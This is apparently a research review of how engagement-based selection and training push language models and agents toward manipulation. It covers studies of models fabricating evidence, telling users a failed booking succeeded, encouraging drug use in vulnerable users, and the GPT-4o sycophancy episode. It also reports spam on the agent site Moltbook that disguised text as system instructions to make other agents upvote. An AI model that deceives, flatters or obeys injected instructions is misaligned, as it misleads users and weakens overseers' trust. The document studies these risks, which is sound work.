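Untrained agents chose to collude 76.8% of the time when four colluders were enough to succeed. Training the model against collusion reduced this to 57.1% with one method and 35.7% with another, but the rate rose again in later rounds once agents saw collusion succeed. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion became less common. Agents therefore copied whatever had worked, including not colluding. The simulation lasted only three rounds and used scenarios written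 by the researchers, so it is weak evidence of how far such a habit would spread on a real site.

Shared strategy pools such as EvoMap, which Zhang and colleagues mention, could make imitation easier. If agents upload the strategies that earned them the most karma, other operators can copy those strategies without seeing the posts or votes behind them. Nobody appears to have published data on which strategies spread through these pools.

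Agents are poor at inspecting what they copy. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools for their own use. The most careful of six models refused only 7.3% of the time, rising to 69% when it was explicitly told to check for safety. A manipulative habit could be even harder to spot than malicious code, because a line such as "open with a bold secret" breaks no security rule.

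### How this differs from fine-tuning

An operator who selects among finished replies without changing the model's weights can only get replies the model could already write. Suppose a model threatens a customer in one reply out of 10,000. An operator who picks from four replies to each message will have a threat to choose from only about once in 2,500 messages, whereas fine-tuning could make threats common.

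But editing text can do the same. Wahi points out that one line in a prompt can change an agent's behaviour considerably, while a long addition may have little effect. In Shao and colleagues' 40 test cases, invented memories alone produced unsafe choices. The base model still limits what editing can do, since it may refuse to write threats under any prompt, but an operator can switch to a less cautious model.

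Changes to text are easier to read and undo than changes to weights, but readable text doesn't always have predictable effects. A memory such as "gave refund, customer happy, five stars" looks harmless, but one much like it changed the service agent's behaviour. Restoring one folder also doesn't change other operators' copies.

Selection is also less likely than training to prompt a new safety test. A developer usually tests a model before releasing it, and may test it again after fine-tuning. An operator who later rewrites the agent's persona file has little reason to check whether it still refuses harmful requests, especially if its karma is rising. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent that saved lessons from ordinary software repairs. After three rounds, its refusal rate for harmful code requests had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%. An operator who looked only at coding performance would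 not have noticed the drop.

The model's developer may not notice either. The developer sees nothing if the model runs on the operator's own computer. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can see the prompts and replies, but usually not the karma, which variants the operator deleted or why the operator kept the rest. Each conversation may look acceptable even as the population of agents becomes more flattering.

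Some operators may move from selection to training. Irvine and colleagues describe selecting replies as a first step toward training the chatbot on the same engagement scores.

### How many posts does it take to find the better variant?

A sceptic could argue that most operators see too few posts to select for anything in particular, and just keep whichever variant got lucky. Luck does matter on leaderboards. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average accuracy on six tests. In 391 of these pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to rule out chance, even without assuming that anyone had tested hidden variants.

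They also calculated how much hidden variants add to the problem. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so testing 27 of them gives fewer chances for a lucky score than testing 27 unrelated models. Depending on how similar they are, the 27 variants require the same correction for luck as five to 19 unrelated models. Similarity reduces the chances of a lucky result less when someone compares agents on a social site, because two variants' posts appear at different times and to different readers.

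We can estimate how many posts an operator would need. Suppose that posts by a plain variant get ten votes on average, and that a flattering variant gets two more votes on every post. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of posts required from each variant is then about

15.7 × (standard deviation of votes / difference in average votes)².

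If the votes have a standard deviation of ten, the operator needs about 390 posts per variant (15.7 × (10/2)²). An agent that posted every half hour would take eight days to make that many.

Votes on a real platform are much more uneven. Li cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 Moltbook posts in which upvotes had a Gini coefficient of 0.979. The coefficient would be 0 if all posts had the same number of votes and close to 1 if a single post had them all. Fake votes may account for some of the unevenness, but very uneven distributions are common online. On Chai, for example, half of all conversations ended within ten messages, while one in 1,000 ran to more than 5,000.

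Suppose instead that 99% of posts get about five votes, with a standard deviation of five, and the remaining 1% get 500. The average is still about ten, but the standard deviation rises to 49.5. The operator would need about 9,600 posts from each variant, or 200 days of posting every half hour. Votes on Moltbook are even more unequal than in this example, which has a Gini coefficient of only about 0.7.

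The operator needs far fewer posts if it limits the influence of hits. If each hit counts as only 20 votes, the standard deviation falls to about 5.2, and about 110 posts per variant are enough. Irvine and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by excluding conversations of more than 100 messages from their averages. But an operator that limits the influence of hits learns little about which variant produces more of them, which may be what it cares about most.

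Few operators will run a formal test, and most will probably keep whichever variant has the higher average. The table shows how often that would be the flattering variant.

| Posts per variant | Moderate spread | Rare hits | Rare hits, each counted as 20 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 76% | 80% |
| 100 | 92% | 65% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 82% | over 99% |

When hits are rare, an operator who tests each variant on 100 posts instead of ten gets a less reliable answer. A trial with ten posts per variant usually produces no hits, so ordinary posts decide the result. With 100 posts each, at least one will probably be a hit, and the variant with more hits wins regardless of its ordinary posts.

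The sceptic is therefore right that an operator who compares two variants over ten posts has no good evidence that either is better, but selection across many operators doesn't require such evidence. If 1,000 operators each ran this small trial with rare hits, about 760 would keep the flattering variant, although hardly any could show that it had performed better. Their lucky and unlucky results would mostly cancel out, and the share of flattering variants would rise from half to about three quarters.

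Noise also hides small effects more than large ones. If flattery added five votes per post instead of two, an operator who limited the influence of hits would need only about 17 posts per variant to detect it. Detecting a modest improvement in accuracy that added half a vote would take about 1,700. An operator with a week's worth of posts could therefore detect the gain from flattery but miss the gain from accuracy. Chai could detect much smaller effects because it had thousands of users in each group, so noise is least likely to prevent selection for manipulation when a large company does the selecting.

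## What happens when models are trained on audience approval?

A company with enough users can also train its model on their reactions, instead of only selecting the replies they like best. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether this training makes models less honest. The name comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* explains. In a 2014 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander used it for races to the bottom, in which competition pushes everyone toward an outcome nobody wanted.

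### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, on three tasks. The models turned Amazon product descriptions into sales pitches, candidates' biographies into campaign speeches, and news articles into social media posts. They had instructions to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

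For each source text, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, including film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each one commented on the messages and chose between them.

El and Zou used these reactions in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing message and trains the model to produce the winner, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Training tries to minimise a number called the loss, which in this case is

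rejection loss = −E[log π(m | a)].

Here, a is the source text, m is the winning message with its reasoning, π(m | a) is the probability the model assigns to m, and E is the average over the training texts. The loss falls as winning messages become more probable.

Text feedback also trains the model to predict the audience's comments:

text-feedback loss = rejection loss − λ × E[Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)].

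Here tᵢ is the comment by audience member i, m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, and the sum runs over all 20 members. The weight λ was 1. El and Zou hoped that a model would learn more from the reasons for a choice than from the choice alone.

Neither formula has a term for accuracy. The audience members also saw only the two messages, so they couldn't check a pitch against the original product description.

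After training, each model competed against its untrained version, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. In the table, the first number in each pair is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback. A gain of 6 points means the trained model won 56% of the choices instead of 50%.

| Behaviour flagged by GPT-4o | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
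|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.08 / 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.43% / 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 6.26 / 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.41% / 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 2.41 / 3.04 | 5.70% | 6.97% / 7.23% |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 4.16 / 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% / 6.41% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 2.41 / 3.04 | 26.69% | 30.01% / 29.87% |
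| Populism in elections | Llama | 4.16 / 4.87 | 23.02% | 24.45% / 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 5.44 / 7.51 | 1.66% | 3.97% / 4.79% |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 2.82 / 2.43 | 7.78% | 6.64% / 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 5.44 / 7.51 | 1.60% | 1.69% / 1.86% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Llama | 2.82 / 2.43 | 0.98% | 1.24% / 1.37% |

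### How large were the effects?

The best-known result is that a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, but the first figure is a change in percentage points and the second is a relative increase. Qwen's win rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, while the share of its posts flagged for disinformation rose by 3.1 points, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Measured in percentage points, engagement rose more than disinformation.

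The abstract also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama after text feedback. Misrepresentation rose by only 5.7% with rejection fine-tuning. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from one model and one method. The abstract that El and Zou presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has the same mismatches.

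Many of the increases are also small in absolute terms. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more flagged pitches out of 1,024. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57.1% after rejection fine-tuning, from about nine pitches to 15, while its sales hardly improved. Training may have made Qwen slightly less honest without helping it sell, or the difference may be due to chance.

We can roughly estimate how much luck matters by treating the messages as independent samples. Qwen's rise in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is then about four times its standard error. None of the increases in Qwen's other four rows, or in any of Llama's, reaches twice its standard error. El and Zou ran GPT-4o's checks three times but trained each version only once, so we don't know how much another training run would change the results.

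Flagged behaviour increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version, though the size of the increase varied. These comparisons aren't independent, since the two methods start from the same model and a speech can count as both populism and disinformation. Still, a pattern this consistent would be surprising if training had no effect.

Both exceptions are Llama's social media posts, which gained likes while becoming less likely to contain disinformation. Llama started with far more flagged posts than Qwen, and text feedback brought the two models to similar levels. El and Zou report an average increase of 71.1% in social media disinformation, but this figure averages relative changes, so Qwen's low starting point strongly affects it. Pooling the two models' posts gives a flagged share that rises from 4.7% to about 5.2% with text feedback, an increase of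 only 9%.

### What the checks counted

GPT-4o labelled a message as disinformation if it contained a number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source text. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78, an error this check should catch. But the check would also flag a correct statistic that the model remembered from elsewhere, and it would miss an invented quotation without a number. The populism check looked for charged phrases such as "fight for the people", which a candidate can use without deceiving anyone.

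Human annotators checked 20 examples of each behaviour and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, except on unsafe encouragement, where GPT-4o missed four of the ten posts they considered harmful. Twenty examples are enough to show that GPT-4o's checks broadly work, but not to rule out an error rate of 1% or 2%, and many of the changes in the table are smaller than that.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. Populism rose by an average of 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. The behavior a model learns therefore depends partly on the audience whose approval it is trained on.

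In the most realistic test, 38 people compared sales pitches for 49 products. They preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its result with simulated customers. This is good evidence that training on a simulated audience can make messages more attractive to real people. Most of the advantage probably came from something other than dishonesty, such as a livelier style. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of this model's pitches as misrepresentation, so we would expect about one among the 49.

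Even so, an operator who trained on sales would get the extra misrepresentation along with the better style. Each training run took only one to two hours on a single graphics processor, although OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election task when El and Zou tried it there.

### A larger effect in a simulated courtroom

A newer experiment makes fabrication easier to identify and finds much more of it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. After each of three exchanges, a larger Qwen model playing the juror reported the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in this probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

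When the juror started with a 10% chance of convicting, the untrained 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised that chance by 49 percentage points on average. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the prosecutor raised it by 86 points. During training, its fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. It also misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

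Training against a more sceptical juror led to fabrications in nearly all trials, compared with 73% after training against a juror who started at 50%. Scepticism evidently doesn't protect an audience if inventing evidence still works.

The trained models also fabricated substantially more than before training in tasks outside the courtroom, when they played a seller inviting a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient.

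Wei and colleagues then examined which tactics went with larger changes in the juror's belief. Fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure were among the most effective, but so were some honest tactics, including logical argument. The reward didn't depend on whether a tactic was honest, so training could favour whichever effective tactics the model found most easily. This fits the earlier model, in which quality and manipulation both add to the score.

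The prosecutor model may not always have been able to identify its own false claims. When Wei and colleagues asked models whether claims they had fabricated were true, models from later in training answered yes more often, even outside the trial. An operator therefore can't rely on a trained agent to report its own fabrications.

The same large Qwen model served as both the juror and the judge that counted fabrications, so any blind spots could affect both measurements. But the increase is far larger than in *Moloch's Bargain*, and it appeared in prosecutor models of two sizes.

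Training on outcomes doesn't always have this effect. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning toward business success raised the deception rate by only two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Fine-tuning toward honesty made the model lie less often. Fifty steps may have been too few, since Wei and colleagues trained for twice as long, but the result is a reason not to assume that rewarding success always makes a model deceptive quickly.

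### Learning which users to manipulate

Most chatbots collect ratings rather than compete for verdicts or votes, and a developer can train on these ratings directly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this with Llama-3-8B. The model talked to simulated users, who gave some replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it to produce more of the replies users liked and fewer of those they disliked, then repeated the process with the new model.

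The original model behaved well in nearly all the tests, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one test, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to use drugs or steal, and rewarded it for supporting them. The model learned to encourage them and sometimes explained how to do it.

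Realistically, not everyone would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users doing so, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to identify the two groups from descriptions of the users' characters. It encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Training can target users in this way because each rating adjusts the model's response to a particular kind of user, so the model can learn different behaviour for different users. But an operator who compares two variants by their average ratings would see very little difference. Even if manipulation turned every thumbs-down from the vulnerable 2% into a thumbs-up, the share of positive ratings would rise by at most two percentage points. If about half of all ratings are positive, detecting a change that small would take roughly 9,800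 rated conversations per variant, by the formula used earlier for comparing variants' votes.

The usual safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Adding examples of safe behaviour barely reduced the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the model was safer.

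Another approach used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked well in every test. In the booking test, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded. Instead, the model learned a subtler way to avoid bad ratings, which was to talk users out of travelling. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

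Ordinary tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. A tester would have had to imitate the vulnerable users to see the problem.

These experiments show what can happen when models are trained on exploitable ratings, but they don't measure how many real users give such ratings. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users and chose situations in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. They also acknowledge that one of their four tests, in which users followed harmful advice and then enjoyed the result, was unrealistic. But the problem wasn't specific to one model. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training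 on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the technical term for this tendency to flatter and agree.

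During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving user ratings more weight can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose, hypothetically, that an honest answer gets 8 out of 10 from the main signal and 4 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4, even though the answers and the accuracy of both signals are the same.

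OpenAI launched the update after its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check because they resembled the ratings used in training. If people reward flattery in training, users will probably also like it when they test the model.

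The update reached all users on 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

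OpenAI also said it would treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, gave expert testers more influence, and planned to let some users try certain updates early and give feedback.

This is the clearest public case of a developer linking user ratings to a more manipulative model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and called its explanation an early assessment. The company has a strong interest in describing the episode as a mistake it has learned from, but it also admits, against its own interest, that it launched the update despite its testers' doubts.

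### Do real audiences punish false claims?

El and Zou acknowledge that real people might resist what the simulated audiences rewarded. People can draw on outside knowledge and penalise a message they know is false. This would make fabrication less rewarding and might keep training from increasing it.

The largest relevant study suggests that people don't do this reliably. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025; later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models that tried to change their opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers assessed the models' claims.

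The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. First, they fine-tuned models on the most successful earlier conversations, which is similar to El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning. This added only 0.26 percentage points to the average change in opinion, too little to distinguish from zero. They also trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the main model wrote at least 12 replies and the predictor chose the best. This added 2.32 points for the Llama models, but only about 0.6 points for models that large companies had already trained extensively.

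The more successful method uses the same kind of selection as Chai, but with at least 12 candidates instead of four. An operator who wants to persuade people may therefore do better by choosing each reply from several candidates than by fine-tuning on past successes, at least with these methods.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues think the models persuaded people largely by supplying more information. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Information density accounted for roughly half of the explainable differences in persuasion, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, it made more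 than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions.

False claims may therefore be a side effect of making many claims, rather than the reason people change their minds. A model that has used its best evidence may move on to weaker or invented evidence. Either way, an operator who selects for persuasion gets less accurate messages, and the people in these conversations didn't penalise the inaccuracy enough to cancel the gain in persuasion.

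They also had little opportunity to punish it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants had no money at stake and no reason to expect to meet the same chatbot again. About 40% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained a month later, but this doesn't show whether anyone had discovered a false claim in the meantime.

Buyers differ because they eventually see the product. One of El and Zou's trained models described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Suppose this claim raises sales from 50 to 56, but ten buyers find that the case is hard plastic and return it. A model trained on sales would learn to make the claim, while one trained on sales minus returns would learn to avoid it, since 46 is less than 50. A real audience therefore discourages fabrication only if people discover it and their reaction reaches the training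 data.

Fabrication could become easier or harder if the buyers are AI agents. El and Zou argue that if people let AI assistants shop for them, a simulated audience will closely resemble the real one. However, an assistant with access to the manufacturer's specifications could check every claim in a pitch within seconds. GPT-4o-mini had no such access in the experiment, so its choices show only how an AI buyer behaves when it cannot check the seller's claims.

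## Did karma shape the agents on Moltbook?

The evidence from Moltbook is messier than the evidence from the training experiments, where researchers set the reward and could compare a model before and after training. On Moltbook, other agents gave out the votes and thousands of operators decided what to keep. But the site is public, so researchers have searched archives of its posts for signs that karma changed the agents that earned it.

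### More posts after a success

The main evidence that karma shaped the agents comes from *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which merges ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents and about a million posts from 27 January to 28 February 2026. For each of roughly 45,000 agents with positive karma, *MoltNet* identifies the agent's highest-scoring post (upvotes minus downvotes) and calculates the share of its posts that came later. If an agent wrote ten posts and the fourth scored highest, the share is 60%. *MoltNet* treats any share above 50% as a sign that the agent became more active after its success.

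Among the agents with the most karma, the average share was about 60%. It fell to about 35% near the middle of the ranking, where agents had only five karma. Below that, it fluctuated too much to interpret.

This share doesn't measure how fast an agent posts. An agent that posts once a day for 30 days and has its best result on the third day gets a share of 90%, even though it never changed its pace.

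Some of the pattern would also appear by chance. If votes had no effect and each of an agent's n posts was equally likely to be the best, the expected share would be (n − 1)/(2n). That is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten and just under 50% for one with 100. The 35% in the middle of the ranking is therefore about what we would expect from agents with only three or four posts.

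Early successes can produce the 60% figure, though chance alone can't. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, 90.1% of posts received a comment in the week before 5 February, but only 32.0% did in the week after, when there were far more posts. If votes became scarcer in the same way, an agent's best post would tend to come early, before most of its other posts.

### Drift from the stated persona

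Feng and colleagues also tested whether success changed what agents wrote about. They selected 9,214 agents with self-descriptions of at least 50 characters and at least three posts. They used a small language model to convert each description and post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each post's embedding and that of its author's description, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For each agent, they averaged this similarity separately over the posts before its best post and the posts after it.

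For 71.0% of the agents, later posts were less similar to the description than earlier ones. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Agents with very successful posts were especially likely to drift this way.

The study has no control group, such as agents of the same age whose posts got few votes, which matters because similarity also fell with time. Feng and colleagues followed agents that stayed active for at least a week and averaged the similarity of everything each one had written so far. This average fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh, regardless of votes. If the agents wrote the same amount each day and drifted steadily, their similarity on the seventh day alone was about 0.443, a drop of 0.066 in a week, compared with 0.089 around the best post. The two drops aren't strictly comparable, because the weekly one includes comments.

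Similarity might fall without any reward because of what agents post first. Jiang and colleagues noticed that many agents' first post was an introduction or a check-in, and an agent that introduces itself will probably repeat much of its profile.

Feng and colleagues also chose the best post in hindsight. Suppose an agent's post gets 50 votes in its first week, the agent changes its style in response, and a post in its third week gets 60 votes. They would count the third-week post as the reward, so most of the agent's reaction to its first success would fall in the "before" period.

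Token minting may be an even bigger problem. About 57% of the posts in the dataset were short pieces of code for claiming units of a digital token, and agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. Feng and colleagues do not report removing these posts before measuring drift. Suppose a minting post has a similarity of 0.05 to a typical description, while an agent's ordinary posts stay at 0.345 throughout. If the agent wrote no minting posts before its best post and they made up 30% of its posts afterwards, its average would fall to about 0.256, so minting could explain the whole decline.

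The baseline is puzzling too. Feng and colleagues paired posts and comments with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents and found a median similarity of 0.49, higher than both 0.345 and 0.256. Either they calculated similarity differently in the two analyses, or agents' posts didn't match their own descriptions even before the success.

Even real drift from a persona wouldn't have to involve manipulation. An agent that describes itself as a gardening assistant but starts writing accurate posts about databases has drifted far from its persona without deceiving anyone.

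### Did karma measure anything?

Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and concluded that karma didn't work as a reputation system, though it looked like one. More than half of the posts and 97.3% of the comments received no upvotes. They found only 1,084 downvotes among 6.7 million comments. The correlation between a post's word count and its upvotes was only 0.063.

Karma was also almost uncorrelated with an agent's total number of posts and comments (a correlation of 0.050). The account with the most karma had 235,000 points but only four posts. Even if each had received 7,858 upvotes, the highest number in the dataset, they would account for only about 31,000 points. The researchers infer that someone allocated the karma from outside. It may also be left over from the inflated vote counts of the first days, if Moltbook later corrected the posts but not the profiles.

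The karma data have other inconsistencies. Zerhoudi and colleagues give karma's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, as 0.966 in one passage and 0.935 in others. Both values mean that a few accounts held nearly all the karma. The top account in Feng and colleagues' data had 14.6 million karma, about 60 times as much as the top account in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, so at least one of the datasets probably contains errors or outdated totals.

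Karma could have shaped agents despite its weak correlation with activity. An agent that posts on a fixed schedule might still change what it writes in response to karma. A few extreme accounts can also distort a correlation. The five accounts with the most karma held 551,000 points, about 17% of the total, despite averaging only ten posts each.

A better reason for doubt is that many agents may never have seen the votes on their posts. Until around 1 March, Moltbook's heartbeat checklist didn't tell agents to check the responses to their own posts, and 91.4% of authors never commented under a post of their own. Feng and colleagues looked for effects of karma in the month ending on 28 February, when agents had no routine instruction to check. Some agents may have checked anyway, and operators could read the votes on the website.

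### Karma and attention

Posts by agents with more karma tended to get more attention. Among the features that Zerhoudi and colleagues compared, the posting agent's karma best predicted whether a post got a response, ahead of follower count and post length. Posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma got a response 95.8% of the time and 132 comments on average.

An agent's karma is a running total, so it can include votes on the same posts whose success it is supposed to predict. Popular posts would raise an agent's karma even if nobody looked at its profile. The link between karma and post success therefore doesn't prove that karma attracts readers.

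Posts by agents with negative karma averaged 63 comments, about 12 times the site average. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to provocative accounts that set off waves of automated replies. The most commented post had 99,463 comments by the site's own count but only two upvotes. An operator who selects for comments would therefore copy the kind of agent that an operator who selects for karma would delete.

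Agents sometimes expressed disapproval in words instead of votes. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed token minting in communities devoted to other subjects, and 305 of them were complaints about it. In one, an agent objected that every other post was "mint spam". Unlike downvotes, such complaints don't change the spammer's karma.

### How much of the content was manipulative?

Karma could have favoured manipulation even if it had little effect on individual agents, as long as manipulative posts were common and earned more votes than other posts. Several teams have estimated how common manipulative posts were.

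*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February, and labelled 18.28% of them toxic, manipulative or malicious. Jiang and colleagues had used nearly the same definitions of these three categories for posts up to 31 January. Zerhoudi and colleagues later extended Jiang and colleagues' labels to 2.5 million posts and comments by giving each item the label of the examples it most resembled.

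| Study | Toxic | Manipulative | Malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 10.44% | 6.71% | 1.43% | 18.58% |
| 10a Labs | 3.7% | 12.88% | 1.48% | 18.28% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 3.1% | 17.3% | 7.2% | 27.6% |

The first two totals are made up of different kinds of content, so they may not confirm each other as they appear to. Jiang and colleagues found mostly insults and hate speech, while 10a Labs found mostly manipulation, possibly because Jiang and colleagues had a separate "edgy" category for irony and mild provocation. Without one, 10a Labs's model had to label borderline posts either benign or harmful. 10a Labs warns that its manipulative category may be too broad, and human reviewers disagreed with the model's labels most often in that category.

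The higher total from Zerhoudi and colleagues may be partly due to their method, which represented each label by 20 typical points. Malicious posts made up 1.43% of the examples but got as many points as safe posts, which made up 73%. This probably led the method to label too many items as malicious.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched posts and comments up to 5 February for text patterns typical of seven kinds of attack, including hidden instructions, attempts to extract data and social engineering (tricking a target into doing something unsafe). It reports that about 4% of the content matched, although its count of 15,915 attacks among 483,065 items comes to 3.3%. *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports just over 2% for hidden instructions alone.

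None of these figures measures manipulation in the broader sense. The three studies in the table share a definition that covers hostility to humans, even as a joke, but not ordinary insincere praise. Pattern matching will miss flattering replies and well-written lies. The 10a Labs figure of 12.88% is the closest estimate for posts, but it could be too high or too low.

### Karma for Karma

One burst of spam had a large effect on these statistics. On 31 January, an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 nearly identical posts in one minute. They offered "Karma for Karma" and ended with the slogan "No more humans". Moltbook's instructions at the time set a limit of one post every 30 minutes, and at that rate the posts would have taken 104 days.

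According to 10a Labs' reconstruction, a single post appeared at 04:24 UTC, apparently as a test. At 15:49, a related account, thehackerman, published 199 posts in one minute, and the main flood followed at 16:06. Later that afternoon, the same two accounts published another 1,884 posts that opened with a friendly greeting and contained text disguised as system instructions, meant to make other agents upvote and follow. 10a Labs thinks one operator was probably behind both campaigns.

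Together, the campaigns produced 7,179 posts, about 17% of everything 10a Labs classified as harmful. Without them, the harmful share would fall from 18.28% to about 15.6%.

Flooding distorted the smaller dataset much more. Jiang and colleagues found that 4,995 of the dataset's 8,244 harmful posts came in the hour of the main flood, as did 86% of the posts they labelled toxic. Without that hour, the harmful share of their data would be about 8.8%.

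Jiang and colleagues found that a larger share of posts was harmful during busy hours, and compared this to people losing their individual judgement in a crowd. But if the datasets match, the two spam campaigns supplied about 80% of the posts in the busiest hour. A script that posts thousands of hostile messages makes an hour both busier and more harmful, without any agent losing its judgement. The researchers attribute the flood to a single agent elsewhere in the paper.

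The flood shows that someone wanted karma enough to spam for it. The operator seems to have planned it from the start, so it isn't evidence of selection. It's also unclear how much karma the flood earned.

### Were harmful posts rewarded?

Harmful content was concentrated among a few accounts even outside the flood. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten of 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of it. The ten received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so they faced little punishment.

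It is harder to tell whether these accounts did better than honest ones. Based on the harmful share of each account's output, we estimate that they wrote roughly 276,000 posts and comments in total and received about 0.3 upvotes per item. That is less than the average post (2.4) but more than the average comment (0.13). Without knowing how many of the items were posts, we can't say whether harmful content earned more votes than harmless content, but writing a great deal of it clearly raised their total karma.

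Zhang, Mei and colleagues report that posts matching their attack patterns had an average score of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for other posts. But more than half of all the points that attack posts earned came from four posts with scores between 585,886 and 730,718. Someone had probably inflated these scores, since two of them differed by only ten votes and all four were far higher than the number of agents in the dataset, 27,269. The same paper quotes a post with working code for casting many votes at once.

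Attack posts also drew about twice as many comments as other posts, but many of those comments didn't express approval. Zhang, Mei and colleagues classified 17.0% of the responses as philosophical discussion, 7.5% as warnings or other defensive reactions, and 4.9% as compliance.

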